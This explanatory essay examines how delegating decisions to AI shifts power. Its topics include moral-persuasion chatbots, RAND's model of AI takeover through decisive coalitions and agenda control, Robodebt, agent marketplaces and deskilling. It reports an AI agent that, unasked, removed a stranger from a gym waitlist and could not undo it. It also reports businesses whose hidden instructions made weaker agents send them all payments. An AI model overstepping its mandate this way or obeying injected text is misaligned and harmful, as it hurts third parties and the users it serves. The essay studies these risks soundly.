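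NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* describes a case that Australia's public broadcaster, ABC, reported in August 2026. A man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked an AI agent to book him a popular morning class at his gym. Nobody seems to have foreseen that the agent, which used the OpenClaw software and Anthropic's Claude, would find a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed.

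Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Without being asked to remove anyone, it removed the person in first place, apparently to test whether this was possible. He told it to undo the change, but it said it couldn't put the person back. Andrew said he "didn't beat [himself] up about it" but took it as a warning to use the technology responsibly (Engadget, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, 2026). The public account comes largely from what he told ABC, and the company behind the booking software declined to discuss security matters.

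Engadget asks what Andrew could have done differently, since few people would think to tell an agent not to remove strangers from a list. That is a fair point about his first request, but his question about moving to the top was riskier, because a person can usually move up a waiting list only if somebody ahead drops out. A human assistant would probably have understood that he meant "if there is a fair way to do it".

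In the die-roll game, people set a dial towards profit and got roughly what they wanted. Andrew apparently did not want the result he got, since he tried to reverse it. In both cases, the person gave the machine a goal and let it choose the means. According to The Indian Express, a user who hands over a task may not know how much of the process they are handing over with it. Andrew also handed over the decision whether his place in a gym class mattered more than someone else's.

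Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, speculated in The Indian Express that people may come to see agents as extensions of themselves and so feel in control of even very independent ones. That feeling would be a mixed blessing, because people can feel in control of an agent without controlling it. Andrew seems never to have chosen to push a stranger off the list, although the extended mind argument might suggest that he did it himself because the agent was part of him.

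### Advice that changes moral views

An agent that refuses to cheat or harm strangers needs some moral principles, and its users may start to adopt them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and the other for whatever had the best overall consequences.

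In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do enough good that someone who looked only at consequences would accept it, while someone who followed rules would reject it. In the other ten, the harm would achieve too little, so both would reject it. The researchers used the answers to calculate two scores for each person:

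- Concern for consequences, *U*, is the share of harmful acts the person rejects when both views reject them, minus the share they reject when the views conflict.
- Attachment to rules, *D*, is the share they reject when the views conflict, divided by 1 − *U*.

For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both views condemn and six of the ten on which they conflict has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If a chatbot persuades her to accept two more of the disputed acts, *U* rises to 0.5 while *D* falls only slightly, to 0.8. She now cares more about consequences but is only slightly less attached to rules.

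This is roughly what happened. The chatbot that argued from consequences raised people's concern for consequences but barely changed their attachment to rules, and the chatbot that argued from rules did the reverse. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and by 0.98 in concern for consequences. Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

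Lyu and colleagues call this decay slight and conclude that people had internalised the principles. The effect clearly lasted two weeks, but by then the gap in attachment to rules had shrunk by about two-fifths and the gap in concern for consequences by a quarter. People also saw the same dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the influence extended to politics. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that they had not discussed with the chatbot. The researchers estimated that one chatbot, by strengthening people's attachment to rules, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11, including abortion rights, the death penalty, mandatory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. The policies come from both left and right, so the chatbot seems to have made people more reluctant to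 change the law rather than moving them toward either side. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no such effect.

A smaller study suggests that short conversations can have similar effects. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people, mostly of student age, to rate how wrong certain acts were from 1 to 9. A chatbot then tried to make them stricter about acts they had rated below 5 and more lenient about those above 5. Among the 47 who returned after about two weeks, ratings of the acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Among 26 of them, ratings of acts they had judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

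When people repeat extreme ratings, the ratings tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that additional checks ruled this out. Their comparison conversations, which avoided moral topics, can't rule it out alone because the acts in them started near the middle of the scale. The researchers also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally convincing and likable. But people can notice that someone is arguing with them and still like that person.

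People influence each other's moral views as well. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against generally accepted norms. When an AI model gave reasons for those answers, it influenced people about as much as a human majority did. The human majority in such an experiment exists only in the laboratory, but many people outside it may consult the same chatbot, which could make their views more alike. If different groups used chatbots with opposing principles, the groups' views could instead move apart.

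These shifts are not necessarily a loss of autonomy, because changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is part of thinking for oneself. Researchers could check whether autonomy was lost by telling participants how the chatbot had been instructed and then asking whether they still held their new views.

Lyu and colleagues see a paradox in their results, since the principles developers build into a machine to make it behave well may also change its users' morality. Agents may be able to avoid this paradox more easily than the researchers suggest. An agent can refuse to remove a stranger from a waiting list without arguing for a moral theory through 20 dilemmas. The agent could have told Andrew that he would move up only if someone ahead of him gave up their place, and left him to decide whether to wait.

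## Who gains power when machines decide?

When Andrew's agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, power seemed to pass from a person to a machine. Many warnings about delegation describe the whole shift this way. Others argue that the power mostly goes to the people and institutions that run the machines. The two claims call for different remedies. Limiting what machines may decide makes sense if machines are gaining the power. But it may achieve little if a bank is using software to gain power over loan applicants, because the bank can refuse the same people by other means.

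danah boyd, who founded the Data & Society Research Institute, put the emphasis on people in an essay for the canvass by Elon University and Pew. "What matters in all of these systems is power," she wrote. "Who has power over whom?" She thought that asking which decisions machines make misses the point. Many workplace tools, for example, restrict what workers can decide because their designers assume that managers should have power over workers. In boyd's view, technology doesn't determine the outcome, since people can still resist, but it can make resistance more costly.

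In comments published by Elon University, Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design and media arts at UCLA, similarly predicted that AI was less likely to take control than to be "taken control of from the start by already existing power structures and systems". He added that people have rarely, if ever, been in charge of important decisions. On this view, a loan applicant never controlled the bank's decision, so she doesn't lose control when software takes over.

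Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, used ride-hailing as an example. He wrote that the software could in theory serve passengers and drivers, but in practice it serves the company, which wants to know how far it can raise a fare before the passenger declines the ride and how much it can take from the driver before he refuses to drive.

One test of who has power is whether the people in charge of a machine could get a different result if they wanted one. A bank manager who refuses loans when software puts the default risk above 14% can change that limit, so he has the power. But if he starts relying on the software to recommend a limit, and after some years nobody at the bank can judge the recommendation, the managers will have lost much of their control over lending, even though the bank still owns the software. The people who run a machine can therefore gain power at first and lose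 it later.

### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes a way to measure such shifts. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, a group that gets its way if all its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end this power. On a court of nine judges that decides by majority, any five judges form a minimal decisive coalition. Six judges also form a decisive coalition, but it is not minimal because five would be enough.

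Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups are able to settle a matter
- the size of the minimal coalitions, or how many members have to agree
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, or how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

They also describe three ways people can lose power. An organisation can remove people from a decision, add AI systems to the group that decides, or give AI agenda control by letting it select the options that reach the people who decide.

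An example, which is not from Moon and Boudreaux's report, shows how the measures work. Ana, Ben and Chloe award a town's grants by majority vote, so any two of them can decide. The town then replaces Chloe with an AI system, and later Ben with another.

| Committee | Winning pairs with people only | Winning pairs with one person and one AI | Winning pairs with AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 3 | 0 | 0 |
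| Two people and one AI | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One person and two AIs | 0 | 2 | 1 |

After the first change, Ana and Ben can still decide together, but the AI can also side with either of them against the other. After the second, the two machines can decide without Ana, and she needs at least one of them to win. The smallest winning group has two members throughout, so you can't see this shift in power from its size alone.

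If the two AIs always vote alike, perhaps because they run on the same model, Ana's vote never matters. If they disagree about one grant in ten, she decides that one. Whoever supplies the model or writes its instructions, perhaps a company or the mayor, may in effect control two of the three votes, even though those votes are classified as AI in the table.

Suppose the town gives Ben and Chloe their seats back but lets an AI choose the shortlist. The AI forwards two of the three proposals.

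| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Playground | Library | Clinic |
| Ben | Library | Clinic | Playground |
| Chloe | Clinic | Playground | Library |

Ana and Chloe prefer the playground to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the clinic, and Ben and Chloe prefer the clinic to the playground. The AI can therefore decide the winner by choosing which option to leave out, even though only the three people vote and they vote freely. If it leaves out the clinic, the playground wins. If it leaves out the playground, the library wins, and if it leaves out the library, the clinic wins.

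The AI has this much power only because the committee's preferences form a cycle. If two members ranked the playground first, the AI could keep it from winning only by leaving it off the list. But with 200 applications and no time to read them, the members might never know that the AI had left it off. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people don't know about the options that AI excludes. The town could reduce the danger by publishing every application and letting any member add one to the list.

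### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which "a single minimal coalition" is decisive for all choices, meaning that one group settles everything and nobody can decide anything without it. Boudreaux describes this as a world in which AI systems are in control. He writes that people might be unable to reverse it because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

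But the formal description also fits a human dictator, and even a committee that requires unanimity on every question, since the whole committee is then the only minimal coalition. It matters who belongs to the coalition, and a ruler who controlled all the machines would be a person. In one of the scenarios for 2035 in Cascio's essay for the canvass, a very small number of people make the important decisions with AI's help, partly because communications technology makes it easy to pass a decision up the chain of command.

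The model provides a way to count, but it doesn't show that people have lost power anywhere. Counting is also harder in a real organisation than on a committee of three. A loan officer who has the authority to overrule the software but never does would still be counted as a decision-maker. Boudreaux therefore suggests also tracking how often people overrule AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making.

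Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. A rule that every winning pair must include a person would allow one AI on the grants committee but not two. It would not restrict the AI that chose the shortlist, so policymakers would also need a rule about who selects the options.

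### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation can give an institution more power without giving any to a machine. The scheme relied on a simple rule rather than AI, and its key calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper.

According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments to people on benefits, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme began in 2015 and relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year.

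Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. She earned A$2,000 a fortnight while she worked and nothing afterwards. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives her an income of A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she earned nothing.

In a simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$500 when she had no income, but an income of A$1,000 would have reduced it to A$50. The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and that she owed A$5,850, even though she had reported her income correctly and had no debt.

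Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the department's data for the Royal Commission, told ANU Reporter that he had warned about this mistake in 2017 but thought "they can't possibly have done that". He pointed out in The Conversation that averaging assumes steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Students were especially likely to be misjudged, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

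The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients. In *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Community Legal Centres Australia explains that the law required the department to consider what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. Instead, once the system had produced a debt, the recipient had to disprove it, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The department had the power to demand those documents itself. If the woman had worked in a café that had since closed, she might have been unable to get her payslips.

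This shift in the burden of proof may have mattered as much as the faulty arithmetic. An agency using software can make another accusation with almost no extra work, but the accused person still needs hours or days to answer it. An official who had to obtain the payslips before claiming a debt would have had a reason to drop weak cases. Under Robodebt, recipients had to obtain them instead, and some presumably paid because they couldn't.

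The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or almost A$2,000 each on average. Estimates of how many people the scheme harmed are higher. Minister Bill Shorten spoke of 433,000 victims, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number above 500,000. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", SBS reported.

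Agenda control played a part here too, but people, not a machine, exercised it. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that income averaging might require a change in the law. The later Cabinet proposal did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading. Ministers who relied on it were in much the same position as the grants committee that relied on its shortlist.

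The government could have stopped the scheme at any time. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. Nothing in the software caused the three-year delay. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence for boyd and Lunenfeld's view, though such a simple rule could hardly have gained power itself.

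The Royal Commission recommended that departments let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that the benefits agency consult its frontline staff when designing programmes. Experts could see what was wrong with Robodebt as soon as they knew the rule, but they might need months to find a comparable mistake in an AI system that weighs hundreds of factors, even with access to the whole program.

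### Agents in a market

Unlike a person with a government debt notice, a shopper can walk away from a bad offer. AI agents might strengthen the shopper's position further by searching and haggling for her, but businesses can use agents too.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them from Microsoft, built a simulated market to study what happens when both customers and businesses use AI agents. In the larger version, 100 agents represented customers and 300 represented businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a certain dish, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one.

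The researchers scored each purchase by subtracting the price from what the order was worth to the customer, which they set at twice the average price of the items. If a dish costs $11 on average, the order is worth $22, and a customer who gets everything for $10 gains $12. If the restaurant has no live music, the order counts as worthless and the customer loses $10.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. An agent that can read 400 listings may therefore still rely on whoever decides which ones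 appear first.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market, and they rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5-fold. In such a market, a restaurant might gain more customers from faster software than from better food or lower prices.

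Some businesses in the experiment cheated, for example by inventing awards or by hiding instructions to customers' agents in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two smaller models did not. Hidden instructions often led those three models to send all their payments to the business that wrote them. A customer relying on one of them would have been easier to cheat than a customer who read the descriptions in person, since few people would obey an order in a restaurant's advertisement.

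Bansal and colleagues invented the customers and businesses, and the agents didn't learn from earlier purchases. Newer models may also wait for more offers. Still, the customers in this experiment lost money only because their agents made mistakes. The company that supplies a real agent might also earn a commission.

### When one side has the stronger agent

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, examined what happens when a buyer's AI agent and a seller's differ in ability. They had the agents bargain over real cars, electronic devices and properties. Both knew the list price, but only the seller's agent knew what the item had cost the seller. For one comparison, they treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three less capable models as weak ones.

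| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from the list price | What the buyer paid, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | – |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0% to 5.1% | About 1% to 2% more |
| Strong | Weak | 11.3% to 17.4% | 7% to 14% less |

At the 2% rate, a buyer with a weak agent loses about $13 on a $640 washing machine and $8,000 on a $400,000 house. Sellers with weak agents lost much more, and the table understates their losses because it shows the drop in price rather than profit. If a shop pays $80 for something it would otherwise sell for $100, a 14% lower price cuts its profit from $20 to $6. Small businesses that sell through cheap agents may therefore risk more than shoppers who buy through them.

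Weak agents also made mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models in the test, went over the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. Some buyers' agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. Even without such mistakes, agents bargained less hard when they had a bigger budget. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budget settings. Someone who tells an agent "I can go up to $900, but try to spend less" may get a worse deal than someone who says "$600 at most".

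In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee's agent received $100 to spend. The agents then traded without consulting anyone. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that left an employee with a second copy of a snowboard he already owned.

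In two of the three other versions it ran, the company randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large because the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

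Employees with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice, and they had little to compare their results with. They rated their deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for those with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

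Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively also got no clear benefit once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. If power means being able to change the result, the employees had little power over the bargaining, and Anthropic had much more because it decided which model each person got. Anthropic makes both models and ran this small pilot with volunteers from its own staff, so the size of the effect could be quite different among strangers who want to make money.

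In other experiments, the stronger model didn't always win. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents negotiated the price of a house, and the small GPT-4.1-nano often captured all the available gain as the seller. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, found that a more capable model did not necessarily get the buyer a better deal, because capable models tended to divide the gains more evenly. When the researchers doubled the product's retail price, the two smaller models divided the gains more in the buyer's favour, while the most capable model's division stayed fairly stable. The researchers suspect that habits from training explain such patterns better than strategy does.

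That makes it hard for a customer to know which agent to pay for. A large retailer can find out by running thousands of trial negotiations. If a better agent earns it $2 more per sale on 100,000 sales, the retailer can spend up to $200,000 finding and running one. The customer, who is buying one washing machine, might gain $13. So even if everyone can buy the same agents at the same price, businesses will usually have more reason to get the best one. Businesses that control something scarce, such as advanced chips, also have leverage that doesn't depend on bargaining skill.

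### How machines could help the weaker side

The opposing view is that weaker parties have always faced better-informed opponents, and AI gives them help they could never afford before. Zhu and colleagues' results partly support this. Even the weakest buyer's agent got an average of 3% off the list price from a strong seller. On a $30,000 car, that saves about $900 for someone who would otherwise have paid full price to avoid haggling. A strong agent would have saved about $1,800, so all customers can save money even as the gap between those with strong and weak agents grows.

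This comparison includes only negotiations that every pairing of agents completed successfully, and it leaves out the cost of the agents' worst mistakes. It also assumes that list prices stay the same. If most customers had bargaining agents, sellers could raise their list prices to make room for the discounts, and anyone without an agent would then pay more.

Agents can also ask questions that a person wouldn't have time to ask. Someone who needs a contractor with multilingual staff and a background-checked crew might have to phone a dozen firms, because few list both on their websites. An agent can message them all. In Bansal and colleagues' market, the leading models did better for customers than choosing at random among businesses with the right items, or choosing the cheapest without knowing what else it offered. They did so even when they had to find the businesses themselves.

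Individuals can gain new abilities too. Boudreaux says his agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now write apps and build simulations that he never thought he could. His model concerns decisions that people make together, so his experience doesn't contradict it. He could build an app for his neighbours and still have no influence over the software that decides whether they get a loan.

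Advice would have helped some of the people who received Robodebt notices. A chatbot could have explained that the law required the department to assess each fortnight separately, and drafted a letter saying so. But it couldn't have produced payslips from a café that had closed, or made the department read the letter. Low-cost advice helps most when the weaker party lacks knowledge, and much less when they lack records, money or a way to make the other side answer.

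Another argument for automation is that officials can be arbitrary. Andre Brock, a scholar of race and digital technology who contributed to the canvass, gave the example of a police officer who stops a driver because he is Black and has a new car. A speed camera fines every driver who exceeds the limit, whatever they look like. Yet Brock doubted that technology would solve the problem. Whoever decides which neighbourhoods get the cameras can still treat people unequally. In the same collection, Perrault expected that automating tax collection could save large sums and make it fairer, though this is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement.

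A fixed rule also removes the official who would have made an exception. A benefits officer who knew that a woman had lost her job might have refused to send her a debt notice, just as many of the human agents in the die-roll game refused to cheat. But an official who can make exceptions can also act on prejudice, so whether people are safer with rules or officials depends on which is more often wrong.

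Robodebt was consistent because it applied the same calculation to everyone, which made its error harmful on a huge scale but also easier to prove. If hundreds of officials had each misjudged cases in their own way, lawyers would have had to contest the decisions one by one. Instead, the Federal Court's finding in late 2019 that the scheme was unlawful cast doubt on every debt that rested on income averaging. Australian law already contained a consistent rule that would have protected recipients by counting what they actually earned each fortnight, but the department replaced it with one that was cheaper to apply.

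## Can decisions be taken back from machines?

Once Australia's government was willing to end Robodebt, it could do so with an announcement. If all delegation were that easy to reverse, people could try handing a decision to a machine and take it back if things went badly. Advocates of partnership would then not have to prove as much, and pessimists would have less reason to worry, because people could leave a partnership before it harmed them.

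Taking back a whole class of decisions from machines is harder than taking back one. A bank can overturn a single loan refusal by its software if an employee has the authority and a reason to do so. To return all its lending decisions to people, the bank also needs staff who can still assess a loan, and it has to survive competition from lenders that keep using software.

### Do experts lose their skill?

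The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors who had grown used to this help did worse without it.

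Four Polish clinics introduced the software at the end of 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the introduction, leaving out the first 100 after it at each clinic while doctors got used to the software. Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

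Before the AI software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it. A trial that compared only the two later groups would have suggested that AI helped, even though both rates were lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials have overstated AI's benefits in this way.

Both later rates could also be low because the later patients had fewer adenomas, even if no doctor had lost any skill. The patients did change, partly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics took more people from their waiting lists. Adjusting for age and sex barely altered the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences between the patients. They also didn't know how long the doctors had spent looking for adenomas.

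The fall also varied by clinic. It was largest, at 12 percentage points, in the clinic that started with the highest rate, 39.7%. Unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, with or without AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists another objection, that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number still fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, roughly the same proportion as the detection rate. The result for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, is more reassuring. Doctors found about 0.06 per examination in both periods, though the study was too small to rule out a rise or fall of up to about half.

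In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have reallocated their skill rather than lost it. A doctor who expects software to spot growths can concentrate on exposing every part of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. This becomes dangerous only if the software fails or misleads and nobody can still spot growths without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

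### What happened when doctors gave up AI

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their results can't show whether skill returns after people stop using it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again, across 5,013 examinations. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

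| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss in Poland, if real, may be temporary. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival research groups.

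The Norwegian study can't rule out a loss, however. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations before and after AI were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

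A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), resembles the Polish one more closely because its doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period. It analysed 4,712 examinations from 2021 to 2023 at a hospital that installed the AI software in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived improved over time in examinations without it, and the others stayed about the same. The study covered only one hospital, though, and three years of practice may also have helped its doctors.

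These studies give little reason to expect that experienced doctors who use AI for a few months will be unable to return to working without it. Small losses remain possible, and nobody has followed doctors who have worked with AI for ten years.

Giving up AI in colonoscopy might also harm patients less than the enthusiasm for it suggests. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra growths the software finds are very small adenomas, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that using it reduces bowel cancer or deaths from the disease.

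Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regularly switching the software off and recording separately how doctors perform with and without it. This would preserve some practice and give early warning of a loss of skill, though the warning might come slowly. To reliably detect a fall as large as the Polish one, a clinic would need about 800 examinations without AI from each of the two periods it compared. If it did 4,000 examinations a year and switched the software off for a tenth of them, the second set would take two years to collect.

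### Skills people never learn

An experienced doctor has a skill to lose. Someone who trains with AI from the beginning may never acquire it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these, while those who had worked alone solved 74%.

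That gap was partly an artefact. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could meet this threshold by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took beforehand without AI. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant, at 71% against 77%.

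People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect how much they cared about the task.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. The people who asked for answers had probably missed some practice, and Liu and colleagues think they had also come to expect immediate help. Both effects may be short-lived.

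Longer studies are more worrying. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom had unrestricted use of an AI tutor while they practised mathematics. Their practice grades were 48% higher than those of students without the tutor, but they did 17% worse in an exam without AI. Liu and colleagues add that a version of the tutor designed to guide students through the work partly avoided this harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had studied traditionally.

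An organisation can lose a skill even if no individual does. Suppose a bank has 20 loan officers who can assess an application without software. Two of them leave each year, and their replacements learn the job with the software always on. After ten years, nobody at the bank can assess a loan without the software, although none of the original 20 got worse at it. A study that compares the same doctors before and after AI is introduced can't detect this loss.

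A bank could keep its ability to make loan decisions without machines by teaching new officers to assess loans by hand, which takes time and money. Whether it does so may depend on what other banks do.

### The delegation-verification dilemma

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain how people could get stuck. Each player can either use AI responsibly, checking its work when the task requires it, or delegate as much as possible and accept anything that seems good enough.

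Hila ranks four payoffs without giving them numbers. A player does best by delegating while the other checks (*T*), followed by both checking (*R*), both delegating (*P*), and checking while the other delegates (*S*). This ranking, T > R > P > S, makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by delegating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both checked.

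Suppose two small firms prepare tax returns with AI. The amounts in the table are invented annual profits that follow Hila's ranking.

| | Firm B checks | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A checks | A earns $40,000, B earns $40,000 | A earns $10,000, B earns $50,000 |
| Firm A delegates | A earns $50,000, B earns $10,000 | A earns $20,000, B earns $20,000 |

If only one firm stops checking, it can work faster, charge less and take clients from the other. If both stop, neither gains clients, and as people discover mistakes, they pay less for either firm's work.

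Delegating raises Firm A's profit from $40,000 to $50,000 if Firm B checks, and from $10,000 to $20,000 if B delegates. A's owner therefore delegates regardless of what she expects B to do, and B's owner reasons the same way. Each firm earns $20,000, although each would have earned $40,000 if both had checked. If Firm A alone then goes back to checking, its profit falls to $10,000. Hila calls this state "delegation lock-in".

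The trap can get harder to leave. Hila describes what a user gains from delegating by the formula

U = P/C + rn.

Here *P* is the quality of the results (not the payoff *P* above), *C* is the time and effort required, *n* is the number of people who delegate, and *r* is how much each of them adds to the benefit of delegating. In the tax example, clients might come to expect their returns overnight, and software suppliers might stop supporting slower ways of working.

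Suppose *P* is 8, *C* is 2 and *r* is 0.05, in arbitrary units. If 20 firms delegate, each gets 8/2 + 0.05 × 20 = 5. Later, 80 firms delegate, and quality (*P*) has dropped to 6 because errors have spread and fewer people can recognise them. Each firm now gets 6/2 + 0.05 × 80 = 7, so delegating looks more attractive than before even though the work is a quarter worse.

Hila doesn't think lock-in is inevitable. Some users care more about understanding or accuracy than speed, and a lasting minority of them could keep others from delegating everything. Small groups can also agree on rules. Hila gives the example of a team choosing whether its members must disclose their use of AI and show where their information came from. Each member does best by matching the others, so once the team has agreed to disclose, nobody gains by breaking the agreement. The tax firms need more than an agreement, because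 each could earn an extra $10,000 by breaking it.

A regulator could remove that temptation. In the example, delegating earns a firm $10,000 more whatever the other firm does, so an expected penalty above $10,000 would make checking the better choice. If inspectors caught one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed $40,000.

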